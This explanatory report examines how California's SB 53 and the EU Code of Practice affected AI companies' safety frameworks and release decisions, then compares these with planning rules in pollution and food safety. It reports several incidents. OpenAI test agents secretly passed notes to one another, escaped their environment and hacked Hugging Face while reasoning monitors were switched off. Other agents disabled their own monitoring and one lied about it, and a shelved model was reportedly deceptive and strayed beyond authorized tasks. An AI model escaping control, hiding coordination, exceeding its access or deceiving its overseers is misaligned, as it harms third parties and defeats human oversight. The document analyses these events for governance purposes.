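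SB 53 fines companies for breaking the framework they publish under the law. OpenAI has named its governance framework as that document, and Anthropic describes its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) as voluntary. Breaking a promise that appears only in a voluntary policy therefore probably wouldn't lead to a fine under SB 53, although courts haven't settled this yet. This gives companies a reason to put their specific promises in the voluntary document and their flexible ones in the legal document.

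One of Anthropic's promises moved from its voluntary policy to its compliance framework. Until version 3.0 dropped the passage in February 2026, the voluntary policy included plans for security audits, with sample checks of whether controls worked and regular simulated attacks by well-known outside testers. The compliance framework has a shorter equivalent, under which the company regularly tests its security controls and has them independently reviewed. The promise is now less specific, but the state can enforce the document that contains it. The lost detail matters only if someone would have held Anthropic to it.

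Both readings imply that the law hasn't changed companies' practice, whether the legal framework translates what they already do or just adds paperwork. Showing that a legal framework matters inside a company would require a decision that depended on something found only in that framework, such as a launch delayed because of a risk that the voluntary policy doesn't cover.

### The case of harmful manipulation

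The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to assess the risk of harmful manipulation, which includes using AI to run influence campaigns or interfere in elections. California's SB 53 leaves it out of its definition of catastrophic risk. So if a company added manipulation to its framework after the Code was finished in July 2025, the Code is a much more likely cause than SB 53.

| Company | Signed the Code's safety chapter? | Harmful manipulation in its published frameworks |
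|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Yes (Google) | Covered by September 2025 |
| Anthropic | Yes | In the legal framework, with tiers from March 2026; not among the voluntary policy's thresholds |
| OpenAI | Yes | In the legal framework from May 2026, without tiers; not tracked in its own framework |
| Amazon | Yes | Not covered in its February 2025 framework |
| Meta | No | Not covered in its April 2026 framework |

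Anthropic is the clearest case. Its December 2025 announcement, written for SB 53, didn't list manipulation among the risks covered. The changelog for March 2026 records "nascent risk tiers" for manipulation. In July, Anthropic (2026) listed the risks in its compliance framework and its voluntary policy, and manipulation was in the framework but not among the policy's thresholds. If the company had just become more worried about manipulation, one would expect it in both.

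OpenAI's record supports the same conclusion. The company tracked persuasion as a risk in its first framework in 2023, but persuasion isn't among the three categories in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Harmful manipulation returned a year later in the document for regulators, though OpenAI's public text gives no tiers for it. OpenAI thinks many of these risks are better suited to monitoring how people use a model after release than to testing beforehand. That may well be right for influence campaigns, because their harm comes from the coordinated use of ordinary text. But the Code calls for measurable tiers for each identified risk, including at least one that the model hasn't reached.

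Meta refused to sign the Code, so it provides a rough comparison with the companies that signed. Its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattack and loss of control. Loss of control is new, and both the Code and SB 53 cover it. The framework leaves out manipulation, which only the Code names. We would expect this if the Code explains why the signatories added manipulation. But Meta is only one company, and it presented the wider coverage as a response to more capable models.

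Three companies fit the pattern less clearly. Amazon signed the Code, but its only public framework in Zhu's collection predates the final Code and doesn't cover manipulation. Signatories send their frameworks to the European AI Office, so Amazon may have a newer one that isn't public. NVIDIA, which makes AI chips, included persuasion and manipulation in February 2025, five months before the final Code, although drafts were already circulating. Google DeepMind's September 2025 version came out seven weeks after the EU duties began. That timing is consistent with the Code being the cause, but it doesn't show that Google would otherwise have left manipulation out.

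xAI had two broad categories in August 2025, malicious use and loss of control, so SB 53 can't explain why it covers loss of control. The Code's influence is easier to see in the company's vocabulary. xAI's framework from December 2025 had a numerical condition for releasing a model, a dishonesty rate below one in two on a test called MASK. That was a very generous limit, but anyone could check it. By June 2026, xAI had replaced it with "systemic risk acceptance criteria" and a margin of safety, which are the Code's terms, and the number had gone. The Code asks for measurable tiers, so xAI seems to have adopted its language while moving away from what it requires.

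The Code very probably led at least two companies to add manipulation to the risks their documents cover. Anthropic and OpenAI both leave it out of the frameworks they call their own, which is the best textual support for the suspicious reading. Google DeepMind has a single framework and added manipulation there, alongside the risks it already tracked.

### Fuller frameworks, looser promises

The new versions add many commitments and loosen many old ones. Zhu traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions by seven companies. The companies added 173 commitments, 57 of them in Meta's April 2026 revision alone. But 75% of their material changes to existing commitments weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Google DeepMind's threshold for models that speed up AI progress once gave twice the 2020–2024 rate as an example. In September 2025, the company replaced this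 with progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" and said it had sharpened its definitions. Several companies also loosened their pledges to pause development.

Companies sometimes cited the law as their reason for a change. Microsoft used to discuss possible improvements to its framework every six months. In February 2026 it changed this to at least every twelve months, and its changelog explained that the new schedule aligned with "regulatory obligations". Twelve months is the longest gap the Code allows between reviews, so the change moved Microsoft's schedule toward the legal minimum. The changelog is unusually direct evidence that a rule changed what a company wrote.

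Zhu also tested whether readers could learn what had changed from the companies' own explanations, which SB 53 now requires for material changes. Readers would have missed 64% of material changes if the explanation had to identify the commitment and the direction of the change, and 30% if it only had to mention the general topic. By the stricter standard, they would have missed 60% in three revisions before SB 53 took effect and 67% in five afterwards. This sample of eight revisions is too small to show that the law made the explanations worse, but it shows no improvement.

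xAI published no explanation for any of its four revisions. For the one in June 2026, Zhu counted 44 material changes, 24 of which loosened an existing commitment. SB 53 doesn't define a material modification, but it would be surprising if 44 changes of this kind didn't add up to one, in which case xAI owed the public a justification.

These counts depend heavily on judgment. Zhu was the only human coder, and the others were Claude models, made by one of the companies in the study. The coders mostly agreed on which changes were material and on the direction of those changes. They agreed much less on whether a company had properly announced a change, so the 75% figure is more reliable than the 64% figure.

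Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reached a similar view of the new frameworks through expert review. Seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to June 3, 2026. The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, and reviewers could weight the indicators as they saw fit, so the grades are informed opinions more than measurements. The index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published fuller frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached, but that the frameworks "have weak teeth" because they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear authority to decide.

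The recommendations to individual companies show what weak authority means in practice. At OpenAI, executives can overrule the Safety Advisory Group, and the index recommends ending that power. At Google DeepMind, it is unclear which internal body could halt a release without the executives' agreement. At xAI, no procedure connects a crossed threshold to a decision about release. These are much the same weaknesses in governance that Stelling and colleagues had found before SB 53 took effect, and neither SB 53 nor the Code requires a company to give anyone a veto over its executives. (Whether companies followed their frameworks when they released models is a separate question.)

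Mistral, which is based in Paris and signed the Code, finished last in the index. By June 2026, signing the Code and being subject to European law had not been enough to make it publish a full framework. A company's location makes little difference to which rules bind it, because Article 55 applies to any company that sells a sufficiently capable model in the EU. Anthropic, which came first, therefore has the same duties as Mistral. The index also stopped collecting evidence two months before the Commission could fine anyone.

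Other measurements suggest that companies were becoming less open before the American rules began. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers on how much they disclose about things like training data, computing power and how their models are used. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, a drop that Stanford's 2026 AI Index also reports. Part of the fall may come from changes to the index, which added new questions and several secretive companies in 2025. The scores predate SB 53, so they can't show its effect. But if voluntary disclosure was already shrinking, the law could have an effect just by stopping the decline.

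## Did the rules change how AI models are developed, tested and released?

AI companies held back several models in 2026 and stopped some of their training, sometimes for weeks. The reasons they gave were a hacking incident, a federal order and their own safety standards. None cited SB 53 or the EU AI Act. Over the same months, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 with several of its releases, which OpenAI denied, and California sued the company over the hacking incident.

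### GPT-5.3-Codex and the disputed safeguards

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, in early February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. OpenAI wrote in the model's safety report, the *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*, that this was its first launch treated as "High capability" in cybersecurity, "activating the associated safeguards". The rating means a model might help someone do serious damage by hacking.

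The Midas Project, a nonprofit that tracks whether AI companies keep their safety promises, thought OpenAI had left out some of those safeguards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for extra protections at this level to stop a model from deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The group saw no sign that OpenAI had put them in place before the launch, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026).

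OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that the group had misread it. It said the extra protections apply only if a model also has long-range autonomy, meaning it can work independently for long periods. OpenAI's tests hadn't shown this ability, and its internal experts agreed. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already topped benchmarks for completing tasks on its own.

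OpenAI may be right about the wording, but it handled uncertainty inconsistently within one release. It treated the model as High in cybersecurity without definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. It also acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, but it took the lack of evidence there as sufficient reason not to apply the extra protections. Those protections would have applied if OpenAI had been as cautious about autonomy as it was about cybersecurity.

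OpenAI also explained its interpretation of the framework in the safety report released with the model. SB 53 requires a developer to publish and justify any material change to its framework, and a clarification that narrows a safeguard looks a lot like a change. OpenAI would presumably reply that it was only explaining what the text had always meant. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

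In February, the Preparedness Framework was apparently the only OpenAI document that could have satisfied SB 53. OpenAI has had a separate framework for that purpose since May, so this complaint would be harder to bring today.

The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* presents the Codex launch as part of a pattern in which companies set aside commitments that interfere with releasing a model. The group looks for violations, though, so its list doesn't show how often companies kept their commitments.

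### Missing risk tiers

In the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI committed to assessing new models in four areas of risk and sorting them into tiers. It then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. Forlini (2026) writes in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that none of the safety reports for these releases mentions the tiers.

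The Midas Project alleged in September that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year. It was most concerned about loss of control, which OpenAI's new framework covers but the older Preparedness Framework doesn't. OpenAI had published evaluations of the models under the older framework. It replied that it was "confident" in its compliance and repeated its account of how the two frameworks fit together.

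SB 53 gives the allegation some support, because it requires the report that comes with each new model to summarize the company's risk assessments. If OpenAI assessed these models for loss of control, it owed the public a summary. If it didn't assess them, it seems to have broken its own framework.

OpenAI's best defense is probably that it never promised to publish the tiers and that its safety reports already summarize the relevant tests. In Astra's report, for example, OpenAI said the model was much less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take destructive actions or get around controls in realistic office settings. That result is relevant to loss of control, but readers can't tell from it which tier Astra reached.

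Whoever is right about the law, OpenAI launched these models without visibly using the framework that the state can enforce. It relied instead on its other framework, under which it rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level. This fits the suspicion that OpenAI wrote the legal framework for regulators and uses a different document to make its decisions.

### The Hugging Face incident

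In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks with little human direction) broke out of an OpenAI testing environment and hacked into Hugging Face, which runs an online platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how this happened.

The trouble began during training in May, when agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to leave each other notes in a software storage system. They then used the same system to reach the internet. An internal team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who later handled the problem didn't understand its significance. By July 4, the agents had overloaded the system and caused an outage. OpenAI's security team rebuilt it, which happened to erase the notes, and testing resumed.

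The test had 898 hacking puzzles, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. Agents stuck on the unsolved puzzles rebuilt their message board within days and began looking for answers elsewhere. They found Hugging Face passwords that people had exposed online, exploited previously unknown flaws in the company's software and took over parts of its servers. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

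Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16 without knowing who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI identified its own models as the source on July 20 and announced this the next day.

OpenAI already used software that read its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehavior. This could probably have caught the agents, but the company hadn't switched it on for these tests. OpenAI later estimated that its current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That version was improved using what the company learned from the incident, so the one available at the time may have done worse. Still, the basic failure was that OpenAI had stronger safeguards on the models it sold than on the more dangerous one it was testing.

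OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful attempts, on its latest models intended for release. In late August, its largest planned such run was still on hold. The company now requires monitoring of the reasoning of models above a certain capability whenever it trains or tests them with access to tools. Staff are expected to pause the training or testing if they can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm. The company is also clarifying who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

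These changes affected people's authority and decisions about training, so they are some of the best public evidence of integration at any AI company. OpenAI attributed them to the incident and, separately, to Astra's capabilities. SB 53 had been in force for more than six months by then, and it hadn't led the company to monitor those tests.

### Why SB 53 didn't require a report

California officials concluded that the hack fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The reason is in the law's text, as recorded in AGORA, which defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Two of them, the theft of model weights and loss of control, count only if someone is killed or injured. Another counts only if a catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, has materialized.

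The closest fit is an incident in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. This kind of incident doesn't require a victim. However, it is debatable whether exploiting a software flaw counts as deception, and the law excludes behavior that an evaluation was designed to elicit. A lawyer could argue that this exclusion doesn't apply, because OpenAI designed the test to elicit hacking, not an escape. California evidently didn't read the law that way.

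The European rules are broader here. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that the EU Code covers serious incidents throughout a model's life, including serious cybersecurity breaches involving models that nobody outside the company can use. OpenAI signed the Code, so it plausibly had to report the hack in Europe, though it didn't have to in California.

The changes to SB 53 that OpenAI requested in August would close part of this gap. Developers would have to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise its confidential information (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). This would cover what happened to Hugging Face, but it might not cover the same agents' break-in at OpenAI, where they gained administrator access to a research cluster.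 However, OpenAI also asked for stronger security requirements throughout development.

OpenAI was already adopting such monitoring. If California agrees, the amended law could stop the company from dropping the practice, but it wouldn't be the reason OpenAI started.

### California's lawsuit

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* blames the hack on a culture that puts growth and speed ahead of safety. It alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, missed signs that agents had escaped, and misled the public about its safeguards. It also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", but that passage doesn't identify the policies.

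An OpenAI spokesperson said California's lawsuit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified (Boone 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened, and said the company would keep working with the attorney general's office.

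SB 53 penalizes a company for breaking its own safety policies if they are in its published framework. But the caption of the complaint cites two other laws, on unfair competition and public nuisance. SB 53 could still matter, because the unfair-competition law covers "unlawful" business practices, and a breach of SB 53 would presumably be one.

The state may have had practical reasons for relying on older laws. SB 53 provides only for fines, and its ban on misleading statements covers only catastrophic risk and compliance with the framework. Under the older laws, the state is asking for court orders that would make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged violations. The fines under those laws are smaller. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that they are $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants.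 If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the two defendants' fines would total $400,000. A court could count many more violations, but an order about how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more to the company than the fines.

The lawsuit can't explain the changes that OpenAI announced in August. Bonta's office announced its investigation in September.

### Models that companies use internally

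SB 53 requires a public report on a new model only when the developer makes it available to outsiders. OpenAI never meant to release the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, so the law might never have required the company to publish anything about it.

The law applies to internal models mainly through the safety framework and confidential summaries to the state. The framework must describe how the company reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to use a model "extensively" inside the company. The summaries are due every quarter or on another reasonable schedule the company chooses.

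Kwon and Casper find several weaknesses in these duties and in New York's nearly identical ones. Neither law defines "extensively", so a company can treat months of daily use as research. The state receives summaries without the underlying test results, and has no independent way to check them. Internal models also change constantly. A company might assess a model in January, then retrain it and connect it to new tools in February, without any single change being large enough to require a new disclosure. European officials receive a detailed report on a model only when a company puts it on the market.

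A quarterly schedule is also slow for this industry. Anthropic used Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, internally from February 24, 2026, and announced it on April 7, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026). Those six weeks could fall entirely between two quarterly summaries. Even a summary sent at the end of June might not have warned California about OpenAI's agents, because the people in charge didn't yet understand what one of their teams had seen in May.

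Delaney and colleagues propose a much fuller report, which a developer would write whenever it starts using a substantially more capable model internally. It would cover misbehavior by the model and misuse by employees. For each, it would present evidence about means, motive and opportunity, such as what the model can do, how it behaves in tests designed to elicit misbehavior, and which systems it can access. Such a report on OpenAI's research model would have had to describe how its tests were monitored, and someone might have noticed that they weren't. The laws leave most of these details to the companies.

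### What did hold up models?

| When (2026) | Delay or restriction | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic limits Mythos Preview to selected partners | Company's own judgment of the danger |
| June 12 to July 1 | Anthropic withdraws its two most advanced models | Federal order |
| July and August | OpenAI pauses some training and some work on Astra | Hugging Face incident and Astra's hacking abilities |
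| September | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Company's own alignment standards |
| November | Anthropic postpones its next large training run | Company's wish to improve security and alignment |

The June withdrawal is the only one of these that a government plainly caused. Lawfare's "The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System" (October 2026) reports that the Commerce Department's export-control directive of June 12 forced Anthropic to withdraw the models, and that OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. A government can therefore stop a release within days if it has the power and wants to. But an export order doesn't make a company better at finding or managing its own risks.

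OpenAI's pause on Astra came from a company rule. Its Preparedness Framework requires safeguards before development can continue on a model that reaches the "Critical" threshold. In July, before OpenAI had said anything about Astra's rating, Fortune (2026) quoted Calvin and the Midas Project's founder, who both thought the research model behind the hack already met that threshold. In August, OpenAI said that Astra had reached the threshold and that the company had paused some internal work until it had stronger security, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported. SB 53 is an unlikely explanation for the pause, because OpenAI left the safeguards requirement out of its legal framework.

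OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in October. Reuters's "OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports" (September 2026) quotes the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model does what people intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorized tasks. OpenAI had announced stricter alignment requirements a month earlier in response to the Hugging Face incident and Astra's capabilities. It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

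Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the other delay in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" (November 2026). The company will start training its next model at least six weeks late, in January, and has paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. It will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into more capable AI, a rare public limit on internal use. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. The delay may have little effect on risk. The AI Futures Project estimated in "Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'" (December 2026) that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

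The new laws may have affected decisions in ways that companies' own explanations don't show. SB 53 tells companies to follow their own standards, so a company that obeys the law will often describe its decision as following those standards. The threat of a fine, or a lawyer's advice, might have helped a safety team win an argument that the company later presented as a matter of principle.

OpenAI's own record gives some reason to doubt that the rules changed its release decisions. SB 53 was in force all year, but the company launched GPT-5.3-Codex in February despite uncertainty about the model's autonomy, then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September. The most obvious change in between was the Hugging Face incident. The comparison is rough because GPT-6.1 Astra apparently failed its tests, while GPT-5.3-Codex had only left a question open. OpenAI also released GPT-6 Astra in September despite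 its Critical rating. Still, the incident explains the timing of the company's new caution much better than SB 53 does.

### What outsiders cannot see

The advocacy group ARI warned in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that California would have no systematic way to check compliance and would depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. That is roughly what has happened so far. A small nonprofit found the missing risk tiers by reading OpenAI's safety reports, and the public first heard of the July attack from the company that was attacked.

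According to Xinhua's account of the complaint, OpenAI told the California attorney general's investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times, but it has publicly disclosed only 27 occasions. The attorney general also complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. Accounts of how the hack was discovered also conflict. The state says OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face, but OpenAI has written that its own alert on July 19 led to the discovery and that it then notified Hugging Face.

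The reports that companies send the state under SB 53 are exempt from California's public-records law. In October, OpenAI disclosed that agents working inside the company had weakened its safety monitoring, and one of them then falsely denied doing so, according to ABC News's "OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring" (October 2026). This comes closer than the July hack to the kind of incident SB 53 covers because it involved deception outside a test, but the law would cover it only if it also showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The public has no right to see whether OpenAI reported it to the state.

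From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly report on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The report will be anonymized and aggregated, and the law doesn't require it to cover the summaries on internal use. Ziosi argues that California still needs to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

Ordinary decisions are even harder to observe. If a safety team used SB 53 to get two more weeks of testing before the company had announced a launch date, nobody outside the company would notice the delay, or notice if executives had overruled the team instead. The public record could therefore be missing both cases where the law worked and cases where it failed.

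In early July, OpenAI's security team found that agents had misused the storage system, and the company restarted the tests within days. If California's lawsuit goes far enough, the state can demand emails and meeting notes from that time, which might show whether anyone mentioned the safety framework or the law that makes it binding.

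## What have rules that make firms plan for their own risks achieved in pollution control and food safety?

In the 1990s, fourteen US states began requiring factories to plan how to use fewer toxic chemicals. Around the same time, federal agencies began requiring food companies to plan how to control dangerous germs. These are management-based rules, like SB 53, but their results are much easier to measure. Researchers can count pounds of chemicals and cases of food poisoning, and can often compare companies that had to plan with companies that didn't.

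Factories required to plan cut their reported toxic releases by more than comparable factories did. The food rules probably prevented some illness too, but they also set targets for germs, so the benefit can't all be attributed to planning. The chemical industry's own scheme called for similar planning without real penalties, and its members improved no faster than other companies.

### Planning to use fewer toxic chemicals

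In *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, Coglianese and Nash give the example of Massachusetts, whose legislature required factory managers to write plans for reducing their use of toxic chemicals. A furniture factory might have to work out where its paint solvent goes, look for alternatives and set itself a goal.

Coglianese and Nash argue that this would reduce pollution because companies otherwise overlook cheap improvements, since looking for them costs money. Suppose the furniture factory loses $20,000 worth of solvent a year through badly fitting lids. No manager will pay an engineer to spend a month searching for savings that may not exist. Once the law requires the search, the engineer finds the lids. The factory could still write the plan and carry on as before, but it fixes the lids because doing so is profitable.

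Factories above a certain size report their toxic releases every year to a public federal database, the Toxics Release Inventory. Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, used it to follow just over 31,000 manufacturing plants. She compared changes in releases at plants that had to plan with changes at plants that didn't, rather than comparing their total releases, because a plant in Massachusetts may have been cleaner than one in Texas long before the law.

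Releases fell further at the plants with planning duties. These plants were also more likely to use source reduction, which means producing less waste instead of treating it afterwards. This second result is the study's closest evidence of integration. A plant usually can't use less of a chemical without changing its materials, equipment or working methods, so somebody must have acted on the plan.

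Coglianese and Nash, citing a less technical paper by Bennear on the same research, report that plants required to plan reduced their releases by nearly 60,000 pounds more than comparable plants. This is presumably an average per plant, and a few very large factories could account for much of it. The figure has no time period, so it doesn't show how long the improvement lasted.

The effect could have faded or grown over time. A company might find most of the cheap improvements while writing its first plan, leaving few for the next one. But Coglianese and Nash summarize a discussion in which some researchers and officials expected the largest effects to come later. Information from a plan takes time to reach the engineers, who may only be able to use it when the company next designs a product or production line.

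States chose whether to pass these laws, so other differences between states might explain the improvement that Bennear found. Bui and Kapon (2011), in *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior*, studied other state programs to reduce pollution, such as technical advice, grants, awards, and fees or penalties connected with reporting. They followed nearly 6,500 plants from 1988 to 2003 and used differences in when states started the programs to estimate their effect. The programs reduced a plant's annual releases by 11% to 15% on average. If states with planning laws were also quicker to start these programs, the programs may account for some of the improvement.

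But Bui and Kapon also found that improvements spread to plants in the same industry in other states, apparently because companies learned from one another. Some of Bennear's comparison plants may therefore have benefited from ideas developed under the planning laws elsewhere, which would make the laws look less effective than they were.

### What the reported pounds leave out

These studies rely on what factories report about themselves. A factory has to report a chemical only if it handles more than a certain amount in a year, which for some uses is 10,000 pounds. If it cuts its use from 10,100 pounds to 9,900, it can stop reporting, and its recorded releases of that chemical fall to zero even though almost nothing has changed.

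*Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure* (Stavins and Miller, 2004), a progress report on the research project that included Bennear's study, estimates that up to 40% of the apparent decline in Massachusetts may come from factories dropping below the reporting threshold. Bennear's effect may not be overstated by that much, because factories in other states face similar thresholds. The problem would inflate her result only if planning made factories more likely to drop below them. It might have done, since a manager who has just measured a factory's chemical use knows how close it is to the threshold.

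Another problem is that factories may not report their releases honestly. Bui and Kapon found that fees and penalties for not reporting affected releases only for chemicals that regulators could easily monitor. An earlier paper on similar programs, *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, points out that closer monitoring can raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators can verify the numbers. A rise might only mean that factories had started reporting more honestly.

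Adding up pounds also counts every chemical equally, however toxic it is. Suppose a factory stops releasing 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol, which is fairly harmless, and instead releases 100 pounds of something as toxic as arsenic. Its total falls by 98%. Federal rules on accidental spills require emergency action at 1 pound of arsenic, but not until 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. Measured against those limits, the factory's releases have become 100 times worse. Bennear's result for total pounds can't rule out this kind of substitution.

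AI companies could make a similar switch. A developer might reduce the risks its framework measures, such as help with known biological weapons, while an unmeasured risk grows.

### A scheme without penalties

The chemical industry created Responsible Care in 1989, after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and public opinion turned against the whole industry. All members of the main US trade association had to adopt the program. It had six codes containing more than 100 management practices, but each company set its own targets and decided how to meet them. For example, one code called for continuing reductions in waste without specifying their size.

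King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) examined whether the program worked. Companies graded their own progress every year and their chief executives signed the results, but no outsider had to check them. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so.

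King and Lenox used the same federal database as Bennear, but they weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, using the spill limits described above. Their data covered 3,606 plants and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They predicted each plant's emissions from its size and branch of the industry, then calculated how far actual emissions were above or below the prediction. A large pesticide plant could therefore count as clean if it polluted less than other large pesticide plants. They then compared how quickly members and non-members improved.

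Companies that joined Responsible Care tended to pollute more than others of their size and type. After joining, they improved no faster than non-members, and in the simpler version of the analysis they improved more slowly. When King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, that gap was no longer statistically significant, but this version relies only on the few companies that joined or left after 1990. The evidence that Responsible Care did no good is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it did harm.

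The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade. Only the comparison with non-members shows that Responsible Care probably did not cause its members' reductions. Without that comparison, a member could truthfully have announced a large reduction since adopting the program, and many readers would have credited the program.

Coglianese and Nash describe a government program for metal-finishing shops that could similarly be given too much credit. About 300 firms joined and showed improvements since 1992, but many of these came before the program began in 1998.

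Other readings of the Responsible Care results are more favorable. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. The program may also have prevented accidents or improved the treatment of workers, neither of which King and Lenox measured. They also suggest that the program may have done more to improve non-members than members, by drawing public attention to non-members. Non-members did start improving faster after 1990, while members continued at about their previous pace.

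Comparing this with Bennear's study suggests that planning works better when a government requires it. But the comparison is imperfect, because Bennear covered manufacturing in general, King and Lenox covered only chemicals, and they measured pollution differently. Companies also had their own reasons for joining Responsible Care. King and Lenox thought members could use the program as a kind of insurance, because belonging to it made them look responsible even if they didn't improve.

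AI companies' voluntary frameworks were structured much like Responsible Care, and SB 53 has added a penalty while still letting the companies set their own targets. The chemical industry eventually changed Responsible Care. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) quotes the industry's reply that it had replaced the old codes and introduced a mandatory security program with third-party verification. King later wrote in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that a federal report credited the Fuqua study with helping to reform Responsible Care.

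### From a plan to the production line

Food companies use a planning method called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Point (HACCP). In 1993, *E. coli* bacteria in undercooked beef patties killed four children and sickened 732 other people. Three years later, the Food Safety and Inspection Service (FSIS), part of the US Department of Agriculture, issued a rule requiring meat and poultry plants to use HACCP. National Law Review's *FSIS Reflects 25 Years HACCP* describes this as the end of a system in which the agency had to approve production decisions. In January 2001, the Food and Drug Administration announced a similar rule for juice, citing several outbreaks, including one from apple juice in 1996 (FDA 2001).

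Managers of an apple juice plant using this method, for example, would first list hazards, such as *E. coli* that the apples may carry. They would then look for a critical control point, which the USDA Economic Research Service defines as a point where the plant can prevent a hazard, eliminate it or reduce it to an acceptable level. In this plant, that point would be the pasteurizer, which heats the juice before bottling.

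The managers also need a limit. Food Safety Magazine's *Recent FDA Juice HACCP Regulations* reports that government advisers recommended a "5-log reduction" for juice. Each log is a tenfold cut, so a tank that started with a million bacteria would end up with ten. Nobody can count bacteria while the juice is flowing, so the managers have to turn this target into something a worker can read from a dial. If their tests show that 15 seconds at 72°C is enough, for example, that becomes the limit.

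A sensor then records the temperature, and a worker checks the reading every hour. If the temperature drops to 69°C, she follows the steps already set out in the plan. She sends the juice back through the heater, sets aside every bottle the plant has filled since the last good reading, and finds out what went wrong. She doesn't have to convince anyone that 69°C is dangerous, and her manager isn't asked to weigh the danger against that day's orders.

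AI safety frameworks tend to be strongest on the early steps of risk planning. OpenAI's legal framework identifies hazards and sets tiers, which are a kind of limit, but leaves the response to "holistic judgment". A juice safety plan written this way would tell workers to consider all the evidence whenever the temperature fell, without specifying what to do.

Making juice safe is a much easier problem than managing catastrophic risk from AI. Scientists know how heat kills bacteria, but nobody knows which score on a test of an AI model corresponds to an acceptable chance of disaster. AI models, unlike bacteria, may also behave differently when they are being tested.

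### Did the food rules prevent illness?

*The economic impact of the Food and Drug Administration's Final Juice HACCP* (Minor and Parrett, 2017) studied the juice rule using federal data on food poisoning from 1998 to 2008. It used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group that a rule covers with the change in a group that it doesn't. To use made-up numbers, if illnesses from juice fell by 700 a year while illnesses in the comparison group fell by 200, the estimated effect of the rule would be 500 fewer illnesses a year. Anything that affected both groups equally, such as better reporting by doctors, would cancel out.

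The rule prevented an estimated 462 to 508 illnesses a year. This is fairly good evidence because it measures harm to people and has a comparison group. However, outbreaks come in clusters, and one unusually large outbreak before the rule could greatly change an estimate of this size.

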